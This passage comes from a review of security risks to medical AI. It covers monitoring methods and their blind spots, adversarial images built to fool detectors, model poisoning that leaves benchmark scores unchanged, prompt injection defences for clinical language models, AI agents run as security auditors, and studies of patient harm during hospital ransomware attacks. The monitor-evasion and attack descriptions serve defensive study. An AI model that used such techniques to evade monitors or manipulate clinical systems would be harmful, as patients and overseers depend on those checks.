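Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference from the Polish result. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of skill had time to fade. Staff hit by a cyberattack would be more like the Polish doctors, because they would lose the AI suddenly while still used to working with it. Even a temporary decline in skill could coincide with the outage.

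Experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial may also have had little reason to depend on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Doctors who benefit more from an AI might lose more when it becomes unavailable. Neither possibility has been tested for stroke scans, and colonoscopy is a poor guide to how quickly a radiologist's skill might change.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulations, and separate checks on how well staff perform with and without it. Simulation avoids withholding useful software from real patients, but routine work better shows how staff would cope in an outage. For doctors like Pedersen's experienced group, who gained nothing measurable from the AI, switching it off during routine work would probably do patients little harm.

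## Tests of methods for detecting attacks and failing models

Clinicians overlook many AI errors, so hospitals and vendors need other ways to tell when a system has gone wrong. Hazard monitoring checks a system in use for signs that it is becoming unsafe, whatever the cause. It may show that a stroke model has started missing clots, but not whether an attacker or a new scanner is responsible. Malicious-use detection looks for people probing, manipulating or misusing the system, and may catch someone sending thousands of strange images to a model that still works correctly.

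Monitoring of any kind seems uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, largely because many of their projects were still in early testing.

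### Comparing results with confirmed diagnoses

The most direct hazard monitor compares each AI result with the patient's confirmed diagnosis and tracks how often the AI is wrong. It could reveal tampering at any point between the scanner and the specialist's phone, because it measures the final result. However, confirmed diagnoses are difficult to get. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies accept that hospitals can't measure sensitivity in real time, and suggest using the radiologist's final report as a substitute.

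However, a radiologist who has seen the AI's result may repeat its mistake, and the mistake then counts as a correct result in the comparison. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, that would have hidden the AI's error in 21% to 33% of the readings where it had called a cancer normal. A biopsy, a later scan or a second radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's result gives a better check.

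Some software is meant to report normal X-rays without a radiologist, so there is no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal.

### How many cases it takes

Even with perfect diagnoses, a hospital needs enough of them. Suppose a stroke model normally catches 90% of blockages. The hospital wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test) and detects a real fall 80% of the time (80% power). Under the normal approximation, the number of confirmed positive cases it needs is

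$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

Here *p*₀ is the usual sensitivity and *p*₁ the reduced one. The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and 80% targets.

If sensitivity falls to 70%, the formula gives 19.3, or about 20 cases. The hospital would expect two misses in 20 and would raise the alarm at five. If an attacker instead makes the model miss 1% of the blockages it would otherwise catch, sensitivity falls only to 89.1%, and the hospital needs about 7,000 cases to detect the drop.

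| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed positive cases needed | One hospital, one case a week | 50 such hospitals pooling results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | About 20 | About 20 weeks | Under a week |
| 90% to 89.1% | About 7,000 | About 135 years | Nearly three years |

By the time the 50 hospitals detected the smaller fall, the attack would have caused about 63 missed blockages.

These times assume that doctors confirm each diagnosis immediately. That is nearly true of stroke, but doctors may not discover a missed cancer for a year or more. If confirmation took six months, even the large fall would go undetected for about that long. With 50 positive cases a week across the hospitals, the model would miss about 260 extra patients in that time.

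Pooling also works only if the same fault affects every hospital. If an attacker compromised just one of the 50 and its sensitivity fell to 70%, the pooled figure would fall to 89.6%, and the group would need about 35,000 cases to detect the drop, which would take more than 13 years. The hospitals could also test each site separately, but 50 tests would produce two or three false alarms per round. Averages can similarly hide a problem in one group of patients. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) adds that data held separately by each organisation may limit monitoring across them.

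If a hospital repeated the test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise above 5%, so it would need a stricter threshold and even more cases. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that this method suits periodic audits better than real-time monitoring.

### Watching inputs and outputs for drift

A drift monitor compares recent inputs or results with earlier ones and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. It does not require diagnoses. This is also hazard monitoring, and it can react sooner than an audit, but the difference it finds may be harmless.

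The simplest form of monitoring is to count how often the software runs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes this at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group whose 17 in-house radiology algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly counts for two of them fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, and the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the computer systems had cut the scans' route to the algorithm. Counting would also reveal that a stroke-alert service had stopped receiving scans, provided the hospital counted scans processed instead of alerts and checked far more often than once a week. Mayo still relies mainly on staff to notice and report wrong results.

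Subtler monitors check the content of the images. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested one on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. It combined the images with the outputs of a model that detects 14 conditions. The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, after a delay, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. The patients had changed, but a hospital that took the alarm as a sign of falling accuracy would have been wrong.

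The monitor also needed large batches. Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of men among the patients. The monitor never raised an alarm with 500 images per batch, and with 4,000 it raised one only when the increase reached 40%. A large radiology provider may take days to collect 4,000 chest X-rays, and a small one may take months.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, provide the clearest evidence that drift and harm are different. They made 30 kinds of change to chest X-rays, such as blur, noise and altered brightness, and ran the altered images through two public models. A monitor tracking the model's internal representation, the numbers a model condenses an image into before giving a result, raised an alarm for 97% of the changes, while a monitor tracking the outputs did so for 52%. With unaltered images, each raised a false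 alarm in one or two of 30 tests.

The researchers then changed the representation in ways that the model's final step doesn't use, so no output changed. The representation monitor raised an alarm all six times and the output monitor never did. In two further models, they deliberately shifted the outputs, and the representation monitor missed all six shifts. The four larger shifts made the models' probability estimates less accurate, and the output monitor caught all four. None of the shifts changed how the models ranked patients by risk, so the experiment didn't test a loss of the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. The results suggest that an attacker who altered only a model's final step, such as its alert threshold, could get past a monitor that checks images.

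Monitoring a model's outputs can also miss small attacks. Suppose a stroke model receives 1,000 scans, 100 of them with blockages, and normally flags 90 of the 100. An attack that removed 1% of those alerts would remove about one, and no monitor could distinguish that loss from chance.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial monitoring platform on stored X-rays from two trusts in Britain's National Health Service. Some of the researchers work for the platform's maker. Each trust analysed its own X-rays and shared only summary figures, which removes one obstacle to pooling. At one trust, the platform flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and 90% of those had real image-quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. However, the researchers had set the threshold to flag somewhat under a tenth of the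 X-rays whatever their quality. They don't report how many unflagged X-rays had the same problems, so the 90% is hard to interpret.

The platform also flagged four shifts in the outputs of two commercial products, although neither vendor had updated its model. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of these shifts may be due to chance, because they ran many charts, each with about a 5% risk of a false alarm. They couldn't do the analysis at the other trust because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days. If Abtahi and colleagues are right that poisoning usually takes months to detect, a hospital with that setting would have no records left to investigate.

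### Sending known test cases through the live system

A hospital can also send scans with known answers through the live system and check the results. With a locked model, a single changed result is a reason to investigate, so this method is far more sensitive than counting errors in patients. Suppose again that an attack makes the model miss a random 1% of the blockages it would normally catch. Sending 161 test scans the model had previously flagged would give an 80% chance of at least one changed result. The hospital could do that overnight instead of waiting for 7,000 confirmed patients.

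A test's starting point determines how much of the system it covers. If a test scan enters at the hospital's image archive and ends as an alert on a test phone, the test checks the gateway, the vendor's server and the alert message, but not the scanner.

Helsedirektoratet, Norway's directorate of health, recommends testing each new version of a model on a fixed set of data. It also recommends regular security testing when nobody has knowingly changed the system, because this can reveal unauthorised changes.

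Test cases work best for detecting faults that affect many patients. They miss a backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger, and they miss an attack on one named patient. An attacker who can recognise the test scans can leave them unaltered, so they should look like ordinary scans to the software. Staff need a separate record of which scans are tests so that they don't treat a patient who doesn't exist. Language models are harder to test because their answers vary and the number of possible questions is enormous. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that in the poisoning experiment by Alber and colleagues, harmful answers increased by 4.8% while scores on standard language tests stayed the same.

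### Comparing several independent models

A second model can check the first on every patient, without waiting for a diagnosis. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to check an FDA-cleared product that detects bleeding in the brain. The researchers had no access to the product's internal workings, so a hospital could use the same approach with a vendor's proprietary model.

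The product misread 592 of 2,919 CT scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of those (77%), but all five agreed with the wrong answer on the other 138. Most of those 138 showed either a very subtle bleed or something that closely resembled one. At least one model also disagreed on 848 scans that the product had read correctly, so the product was wrong on only about a third of the scans that produced a disagreement.

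Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter thresholds for a warning. These worked well when the product reported a bleed. When it reported no bleed and only 5% of patients had one, a false-alarm rate of 1.4% outweighed a 0.41% gain in accuracy, so the method was least useful for catching missed bleeds where bleeds are rare.

The study tested ordinary mistakes. An attack on the product's server might be easier to catch, because it could cause errors on obvious bleeds that the other models would detect. An attack on the scan would be harder to catch, since all six models would process the same altered image.

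Abtahi and colleagues propose a broader version, MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity), to detect poisoned models. It would run deliberately varied models side by side, and people would investigate patterns in the models' disagreements. For a pneumonia model that retrains on hospital images, MEDLEY would compare the current version with the previous two and with other vendors' models. Radiologists would then check whether the disagreements were concentrated in particular groups of patients. To find a fault planted at a vendor, hospitals would look for disagreements that recurred across sites using that vendor's model.

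Abtahi and colleagues call all of these configurations unvalidated and have not assessed their cost or clinical feasibility. Fang and colleagues' results support the general idea but suggest a heavy workload. Older versions are useful for comparison only if the poisoning began after their release, and legitimate updates will also cause disagreements between versions. Models from different vendors may share a public starting model or training images, and could then give the same wrong answer.

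### Checking signatures

A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a file with a secret key. The recipient uses a matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed since the sender signed it. Changing one pixel in an image makes the check fail, so the method doesn't need large samples. It helps detect malicious use because it reveals tampering, although an accidentally corrupted file would also fail the check.

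A scanner could sign each image so that changes made in the archive or in transit would be detectable. A vendor could sign the model file to expose a replacement, and the server could sign each result to expose an altered message. If the server also numbered its messages, a gap in the sequence would reveal a withheld alert.

A valid signature doesn't show that the signed content is correct. A compromised scanner can sign a false image, a vendor can sign a model trained on poisoned data, and a compromised server can sign a wrong result. Checking the model file also wouldn't catch the graphics-card attacks described earlier, which corrupt the copy in memory.

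Ordinary processing can also invalidate a signature. Gateways that remove patients' names before upload change the file, so the original signature no longer matches unless it covers only the pixels. The gateway could sign the new file, but then an attacker who controlled the gateway could sign altered scans.

### Detectors for altered images, and attackers who know them

Some detectors look for signs of adversarial images. A recent one adds a little random noise to each image and runs the model again. An ordinary image usually gets nearly the same score both times, but noise tends to disrupt an attacker's finely calculated changes, so the score moves. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) tested this method on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs with four standard attacks. On average, the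 detector caught 94.8% of altered images and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean ones. A hospital group that sent 10,000 clean scans a month would therefore have about 300 false alarms to investigate.

Results like these apply to attackers who don't know about the detector. A detector learns the side effects of known attacks, so an attacker who knows which side effects it detects can try to avoid producing them.

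*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* found in 2019 that simple detectors of altered medical images reached an AUC above 98%. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020) explained that detection was so easy because the attacks pushed the model's internal representation far outside the range that ordinary images produce.

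Yao and colleagues then designed an attack to cause a wrong diagnosis while keeping the representation within the normal range. It weakened all six detectors they tested. One detector's AUC on chest X-rays fell from 100% to about 32%, so it usually rated the altered image as less suspicious than the clean one. With the detector set to reject 10% of clean images, the share of attacks it caught fell from 100% to 0.7%. The attacker in this test had full access to the diagnostic model, but most detectors also did much worse when the attacker knew only the model's design.

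The following year, three of the same researchers proposed a defence in reply, in *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021). It first compresses each image, which removes some of the fine detail an attacker relies on. A detector then examines several stages of the model's processing, including the early stages, where an attack is harder to disguise. The researchers trained this detector against attackers who knew how it worked, and in tests against such attackers its AUC was between 98.7% and 100%. Its lowest AUC overall, 92.3%, was against an older, standard attack.

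This shows that a detector can work even against an attacker who knows about it. However, the researchers chose both the attacks and the defence, and someone else might find an attack they hadn't considered. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) warns that a model can seem to resist pixel changes yet fail when an image generator makes more realistic alterations. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* found that detectors were less accurate at catching small alterations to cancer images than large ones.

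### Suspicious queries and manipulated prompts

An attacker who can't see a model's internals may still learn about it by sending many queries. One technique finds the decision boundary from the model's answers alone, by changing an input step by step until the diagnosis flips. The version in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* begins from 50 starting points and takes up to 100 steps from each, for a total of up to 5,000 queries. A hospital that normally sends five stroke scans a day would take almost three years to send that many, so a sudden burst of near-identical images from its account should be easy to spot.

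Gerhart and Iyangar recommend limiting the number of queries and strictly controlling who can send them, but they didn't test either measure. Both help detect malicious use and can reveal an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. They fail if the attacker prepares on a similar public model, as in the black-box experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, or spreads the queries over many accounts. They also can't detect an attacker who is already inside the server.

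For language models, the equivalent is to screen their input. Sakib and colleagues compared several defences on medical systems in which several language models work together. Some try to prevent manipulation by warning the model that the text may contain false instructions, repeating the task after the text, or marking where the text begins and ends. Others, DataSentinel and PromptArmor, try to detect it, and PromptArmor uses a separate language model as a guard. These defences look for commands, so they probably miss injections that read like clinical notes, which contain opinions and findings.

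*MPIB* tested 13 models and found that the attack success rate and the rate of severe clinical harm could diverge. Failures were more often of moderate severity when the planted text was in a retrieved document than when it was in the user's request. A filter scored only on how many attacks it blocks could therefore rate well by stopping many mild manipulations while letting the dangerous ones through.

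Another option is to check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established links between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when Alber and colleagues did this, the check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of its warnings were correct. This is a form of hazard monitoring because it works whether the cause is poisoning, injection or ordinary fabrication. It would probably miss omissions, such as an allergy left out of a summary.

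### AI agents as security auditors

Many hospitals lack the expertise to test how well a model resists attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, published in July 2026, examined whether AI agents could do this testing for them. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and a written specification. Without human help, it had to write and run the code for four tests, combine the results into a security score and produce a report.

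The tests measured how well a model resisted a one-step adversarial attack and the boundary-finding technique described above, whether it revealed whose records it was trained on, and whether its predicted probabilities matched patients' outcomes. Each of the six audited models predicted either breast cancer from tumour measurements or death in intensive care.

| Agent | Successful audits | Total cost |
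|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

GPT-4o's failures included stopping before writing the report, submitting an empty file and making an arithmetic error in the final score. A hospital would notice a missing report but could easily accept a wrong score.

The two successful agents cost less than a dollar per audit, so a hospital or vendor could repeat the tests after every update. However, the experiment tested whether agents could follow a detailed specification, and none had to find a weakness it didn't describe. The weights in the security score come from an earlier paper by the same researcher, and nobody has validated them independently. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a model is safe, particularly since the one-step attack is weaker than others an attacker could use.

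The agents also needed the model file, which a hospital usually doesn't have for a cloud product. The vendor would have to run the audit or give an outside auditor access to the file. Even then, an audit measures how well the model resists attacks and can't detect an attack in progress.

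## Studies of patients during ransomware attacks

Most of what researchers know about how cyberattacks affect patients comes from studies of ransomware. A ransomware attack is obvious, and the hospital knows roughly when it began, so researchers can compare the weeks before with the weeks after. If someone silently tampered with an AI system, researchers would not have a start date for that comparison.

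### Why harm is hard to measure

An attack disrupts record-keeping as well as care. It may disable the electronic system that staff normally use to report medication errors and other mishaps. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 published studies and found this problem in several. One, on intensive care in India, reported that there were no systematic data on near misses or patient outcomes during the outage.

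Hospitals also have reasons to say little about attacks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) lists legal liability among the barriers to collecting data. Michigan Public (2023) reported that victims are extremely hesitant to come forward. The chief executive of Scripps Health, a San Diego hospital group, wrote publicly about its attack, but the group was still limited in what it could share. Straw and colleagues also collected social media posts, and in some of them staff said they had been discouraged from reporting problems and feared for their jobs.

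The hardest problem in these studies is that an attack changes the mix of patients, because ambulances go elsewhere and the hospital postpones some planned care. If the hospital's death rate then rises, the attack may have harmed patients, or the people who still came may have been sicker than usual. Even if the rate stays the same, some of the patients most at risk may have died at another hospital.

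Researchers have worked around the missing records by using insurance claims, which hospitals file to get paid, or by studying a neighbouring hospital whose systems still work.

### Deaths at attacked hospitals

The largest study, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), linked ransomware attacks to billing claims from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. An earlier working paper with the same title, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, describes the data, which cover 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. The researchers found the attacks through a security company, federal breach reports and news coverage. The claims include only patients in traditional Medicare, not those in private Medicare plans.

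The researchers compared the attacked hospitals with similar hospitals in the same state but a different hospital market, and separately with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. The second comparison is useful because whatever makes a hospital a likely target should be present in both groups. None of the hospital characteristics that Neprash and colleagues tested predicted when an attack would happen.

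The number of patients fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*. The working paper also gives first-week declines of 44.1% in outpatient imaging revenue and 26.2% in emergency patients arriving by ambulance, two figures that are not in the published abstract or appendix.

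The fall in imaging revenue may overstate the fall in scans, because hospitals could lose the paperwork they need to bill for scans done during an outage. But imaging fell much more than outpatient visits did, which suggests that hospitals were less able to scan patients or read the results. Most authorised medical AI is also used in imaging.

The main analysis of deaths covers only patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Nobody knew the attack was coming, so it could not have influenced who these patients were. But it changed which patients came afterwards, and in the working paper the share of inpatients admitted for a heart attack, stroke or sepsis fell by 11.6% in the first week. Comparing all patients treated before and after the attack would therefore mix the attack's effect on deaths with the effect of losing some of the most urgent cases.

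This restriction creates a problem of its own, because the patients in a hospital on any given day are sicker than average. Someone who stays for three weeks is much more likely to be there on the day of an attack than someone who stays for one night. Neprash and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the same gap at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracting it:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{out}}) - (C_{\text{in}} - C_{\text{out}})$$

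The share of patients who died in hospital differed between those still in hospital when the attack began and those admitted in the five weeks before it whose stay had already ended. Before adjustment for patients' characteristics, this gap was 3.95 percentage points at attacked hospitals and 2.77 at matched comparison hospitals, a difference of 1.18 points. Adjusting for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other factors changed the difference only slightly, to 1.27 points, so recorded differences between the patients explain little of it.

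| Version and comparison group | Rise in in-hospital deaths (percentage points) | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, other hospitals in the same state | 0.77 | 21% |
| Working paper, hospitals attacked later | 1.2 | 36% |
| Published paper, matched hospitals in the same state | 1.27 | 34% |
| Published paper, hospitals attacked later | 1.40 | 38% |

The lowest estimate had a P value of 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Both published estimates are significant at the 1% level. Between the two versions, the researchers replaced all the other hospitals in the state with a matched set closer to the attacked hospitals in size and death rate, which probably explains much of the change. The comparison with hospitals attacked later, which didn't depend on matching, changed much less.

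The increase remains when the two largest attacks are excluded, with published estimates of 1.15 and 1.26 points, though the first is again only marginally significant. Deaths also rose more where the disruption was worse, as one would expect if the disruption caused them. In the working paper, the estimated increase is 1.28 to 1.87 points for the 31 attacks in which the news media reported diverted ambulances or delayed care. The increase was also larger among Black patients, at about 2.2 points. Straw and colleagues report that the published paper found larger effects in intensive care and in patients with several illnesses.

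The working paper reports no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, a measure that appears to include deaths in hospital. The published abstract and appendix give no 30-day estimate for attacked hospitals. If attacks killed people who would otherwise have lived for months or years, the 30-day figure should have risen too. Perhaps the attacks hastened the deaths of people who had only weeks to live. Hospitals may also have struggled to discharge dying patients to hospices or their homes, so more of them died in hospital. Or a real rise in the 30-day figure may have been hard to detect, because many more patients die within 30 days of discharge than in hospital and the figure varies more by chance. The in-hospital result is good evidence that something went wrong for these patients, but weaker evidence of how much life they lost.

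### How many deaths

Straw and colleagues report the published paper's estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly* quotes the researchers' earlier estimate of 42 to 67.

These totals seem to be calculated from the percentages, since 69 deaths at 1.27 points and 76 deaths at 1.40 points both imply about 5,400 patients in hospital when the attacks began. The range of 69 to 76 therefore reflects only the choice of comparison group. With statistical uncertainty included, the 1.27-point estimate is compatible with about 20 to 115 deaths.

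The total also leaves out most of the people an attack could harm: patients with other insurance, patients who arrived during the attack or went to another hospital, and everyone affected by attacks since 2021. The working paper found that the in-hospital death rate was 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points higher among patients admitted in the first week, but the change in who was admitted makes that figure hard to interpret. The true number of deaths from ransomware could be much higher than 76. For the group the researchers counted, it could also be lower if some of the patients would have died at home in the same week.

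British studies of WannaCry, a 2017 attack that spread through the National Health Service, are less informative. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found about 6% fewer admissions per day at infected hospitals. Dameff and colleagues note that the analysis found no difference in deaths, but that the attack lasted less than 24 hours. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports a higher mortality index in 2017 at hospitals that WannaCry affected. Such a short attack is unlikely to have noticeably raised deaths for the whole year, so these hospitals probably already differed from the rest.

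### Where the patients went

In the working paper, the total number of emergency visits in each hospital market stayed the same during an attack, so nearby hospitals must have taken in nearly all the emergency patients the attacked hospital lost. Only about 4% of US hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in the six years, but McGlave and colleagues estimate that one in four hospital markets was affected.

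*Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) studied eight attacks in California between 2014 and 2020 that disrupted 15 hospitals. *Drop in ED visits, admissions seen in hospitals targeted by ransomware* (Gotkine, 2024) gives the weekly figures. The attacked hospitals averaged 741 emergency visits and 182 admissions in the week before an attack. Both fell by about 8% in the first week and by more than 16% in the second, then returned to normal within eight weeks. Emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose for up to four weeks, peaking at 7.1% above normal in the third, but admissions there did not change significantly.

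Patient volume initially fell less at the California hospitals than at the hospitals in the Medicare study, but it took longer to recover. The California data cover patients of all ages, and because they include only eight attacks, one or two slow recoveries could account for much of the difference. The California study counted visits and admissions, and Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds* (2024) points out that the study did not examine what happened to the patients.

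Rural patients have a harder time getting to a neighbouring hospital. According to *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack*, inpatient admissions in the first week fell by similar amounts at rural hospitals (14.7%) and urban ones (16.9%). But the University of Minnesota reports a median travel time of more than 30 minutes for rural patients, compared with less than 10 for urban patients.

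### Stroke care next to an attacked hospital group

Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long ransomware attack on a nearby hospital group. The attack began on 1 May 2021 and locked the systems of four hospitals that together handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The two departments were not part of that group, and their computers worked normally.

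| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
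| Median time from arrival to CT scan | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |
| Median time from arrival to clot-dissolving drug | 35 min | 33 min | 29 min |
| Median time from arrival to start of clot removal | 85 min | 79 min | 84 min |

A stroke alert calls the stroke team to a patient who may be having a stroke. The paper's abstract gives 102 alerts during the attack, but the 74.6% increase reported in the text fits 103. Confirmed strokes more than doubled, so the departments were treating more stroke patients, and the rise in alerts did not come only from nervous staff raising more of them during a crisis.

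The stroke patients did not wait longer for a scan or for treatment after they arrived. The departments seem to have protected stroke care while less urgent patients waited, and more than twice as many people gave up and left. However, the treatment times come from very few patients. Only two had a clot removed in the four weeks before the attack and seven during it, and only one received the clot-dissolving drug in the four weeks after. All of the scan and treatment times also start at the hospital door, so they leave out the several minutes a patient lost if the ambulance drove past a closed hospital. The study also did not track how well the stroke patients recovered.

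The study also had no comparison hospitals, so other changes in spring 2021 could account for part of the crowding. Emergency visits rose by 33 a day during the attack and were still 21 a day above their original level in the following four weeks, which suggests either that recovery was slow or that visits were rising anyway. Stroke alerts and confirmed strokes fell back close to their earlier levels, which makes their link with the attack more convincing.

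### Cardiac arrest at the same hospitals

*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) examined cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals over the same 12 weeks. There were 21 in the four weeks before the attack, 38 during it and 19 afterwards. A forecast based on the previous four years predicted 27 for May 2021, with a plausible range of 17 to 37, but the hospitals recorded 41 in that calendar month.

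Pham and colleagues found that before the attack, 4 of 10 patients whose hearts stopped before they reached hospital survived with brain function good enough to live independently. This fell to 1 of 22 during the attack and rose to 5 of 12 afterwards.

The fall from 40% to 4.5% is very large, but it is based on few patients. Four of 10 recovered well before the attack and one of 22 during it. The plausible range for the true rate is about 12% to 74% before the attack and 0.1% to 23% during it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. If one more of the 22 patients had recovered well, that probability would have been about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Four patients left hospital alive in each period, whatever their condition. That is a fall from 40% to 18%, which is not statistically significant.

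The patients may also have differed. Patients whose cardiac arrest begins with a rhythm that an electric shock can correct are much more likely to survive. They made up 33% of cases before the attack, 21% during it and 47% after it, counting arrests both inside and outside hospital. The drop during the attack could be due to chance in a small sample, or to the attack itself, because a shockable rhythm tends to deteriorate into an unshockable one while a patient waits for help.

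Pham and colleagues suggest that longer ambulance journeys or crowded hospitals may have worsened outcomes, but call the ambulance explanation speculative. They lacked complete data on ambulance times, how long patients' hearts had been stopped, and whether a bystander had given chest compressions, so the study can't establish why so few patients recovered well.

### Did neighbouring hospitals have more deaths?

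The Medicare research found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. It covered very different patients from those in the study by Pham and colleagues, which it seems to contradict.

In the published appendix, Neprash and colleagues examined patients who were already in a neighbouring hospital when the attack began. These patients faced a more crowded hospital but not a longer ambulance journey. The analysis therefore excludes anyone whose heart stopped at home a week into the attack. The working paper also reports on patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals in the first week and again shows no increase, but that group includes every kind of illness, and few of the patients would have had a cardiac arrest.

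The studies also measured different outcomes. The Medicare study measured deaths, so it counted a patient who left hospital with severe brain damage as a survivor. In San Diego, three of the four people who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital during the attack did not have a good neurological outcome.

Distance from the attacked hospitals also matters. Each San Diego hospital was less than a mile from one of them, and the attack had closed off a large share of the region's beds. The main Medicare analysis of neighbours covers every other hospital in the same referral region, which can include several cities, so many of those hospitals may have received hardly any extra patients.

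The Medicare study is far larger, but it could still miss an effect the size of San Diego's. In San Diego, 18 of the 22 patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital died. At the 60% death rate of the weeks before, about 13 would have died. Five extra deaths among the 1,722 patients admitted from the two emergency departments that month would raise mortality by about 0.3 percentage points. The Medicare study estimated a rise of 0.13 points across the region, with a margin of error that extends to about 0.4. For the nearest neighbour alone, the margin extends to about 0.9, so a local increase like San Diego's would fit within either.

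Both findings could therefore be right. Patients already in a neighbouring hospital probably face little added risk of death on average. People who have a cardiac arrest near hospitals hit by a large attack might face a serious added risk, but the evidence comes from one city and a few dozen patients, which is too little to estimate the size of that risk.

### Cancer, heart attacks and other care

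Straw and colleagues searched for studies published up to July 2026. For outcomes after cardiac arrest, they still rely on Pham and colleagues, and they cite no comparable study that followed stroke or heart attack patients during a ransomware attack. The subjects of the 2026 studies in their review include hip fractures, intensive care and a hospital laboratory.

The closest evidence on heart attacks concerns data breaches. Security Magazine describes a study of 3,025 American hospitals from 2012 to 2016, in which more heart attack patients died within 30 days in the years after a breach. But only 44 of the 311 breaches were hacking or IT incidents. Many of the others involved lost or stolen records or staff viewing files without permission, so the study is weak evidence of what happens when a hospital loses its systems.

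Studies of cancer patients mostly measure missed treatment. At one cancer service in the review, outpatient visits fell by 41% immediately after an attack, and visits to its infusion centre for drugs such as chemotherapy initially fell by 63%. An Irish study followed five patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted by an attack. Such interruptions can give a tumour time to grow back. It may take years to learn whether these delays shorten lives, and by then other treatments and the course of the disease will have made the effect harder to isolate. A study that counts deaths during the weeks of an attack can't detect this kind of harm.

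Some injuries, such as pressure ulcers, show up sooner. After the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, the share of hip fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% to 3.1%. Another study in the review found no difference in a trauma hospital's yearly death rates between years with and without an attack, but a yearly average would dilute any harm that lasted only a few weeks.

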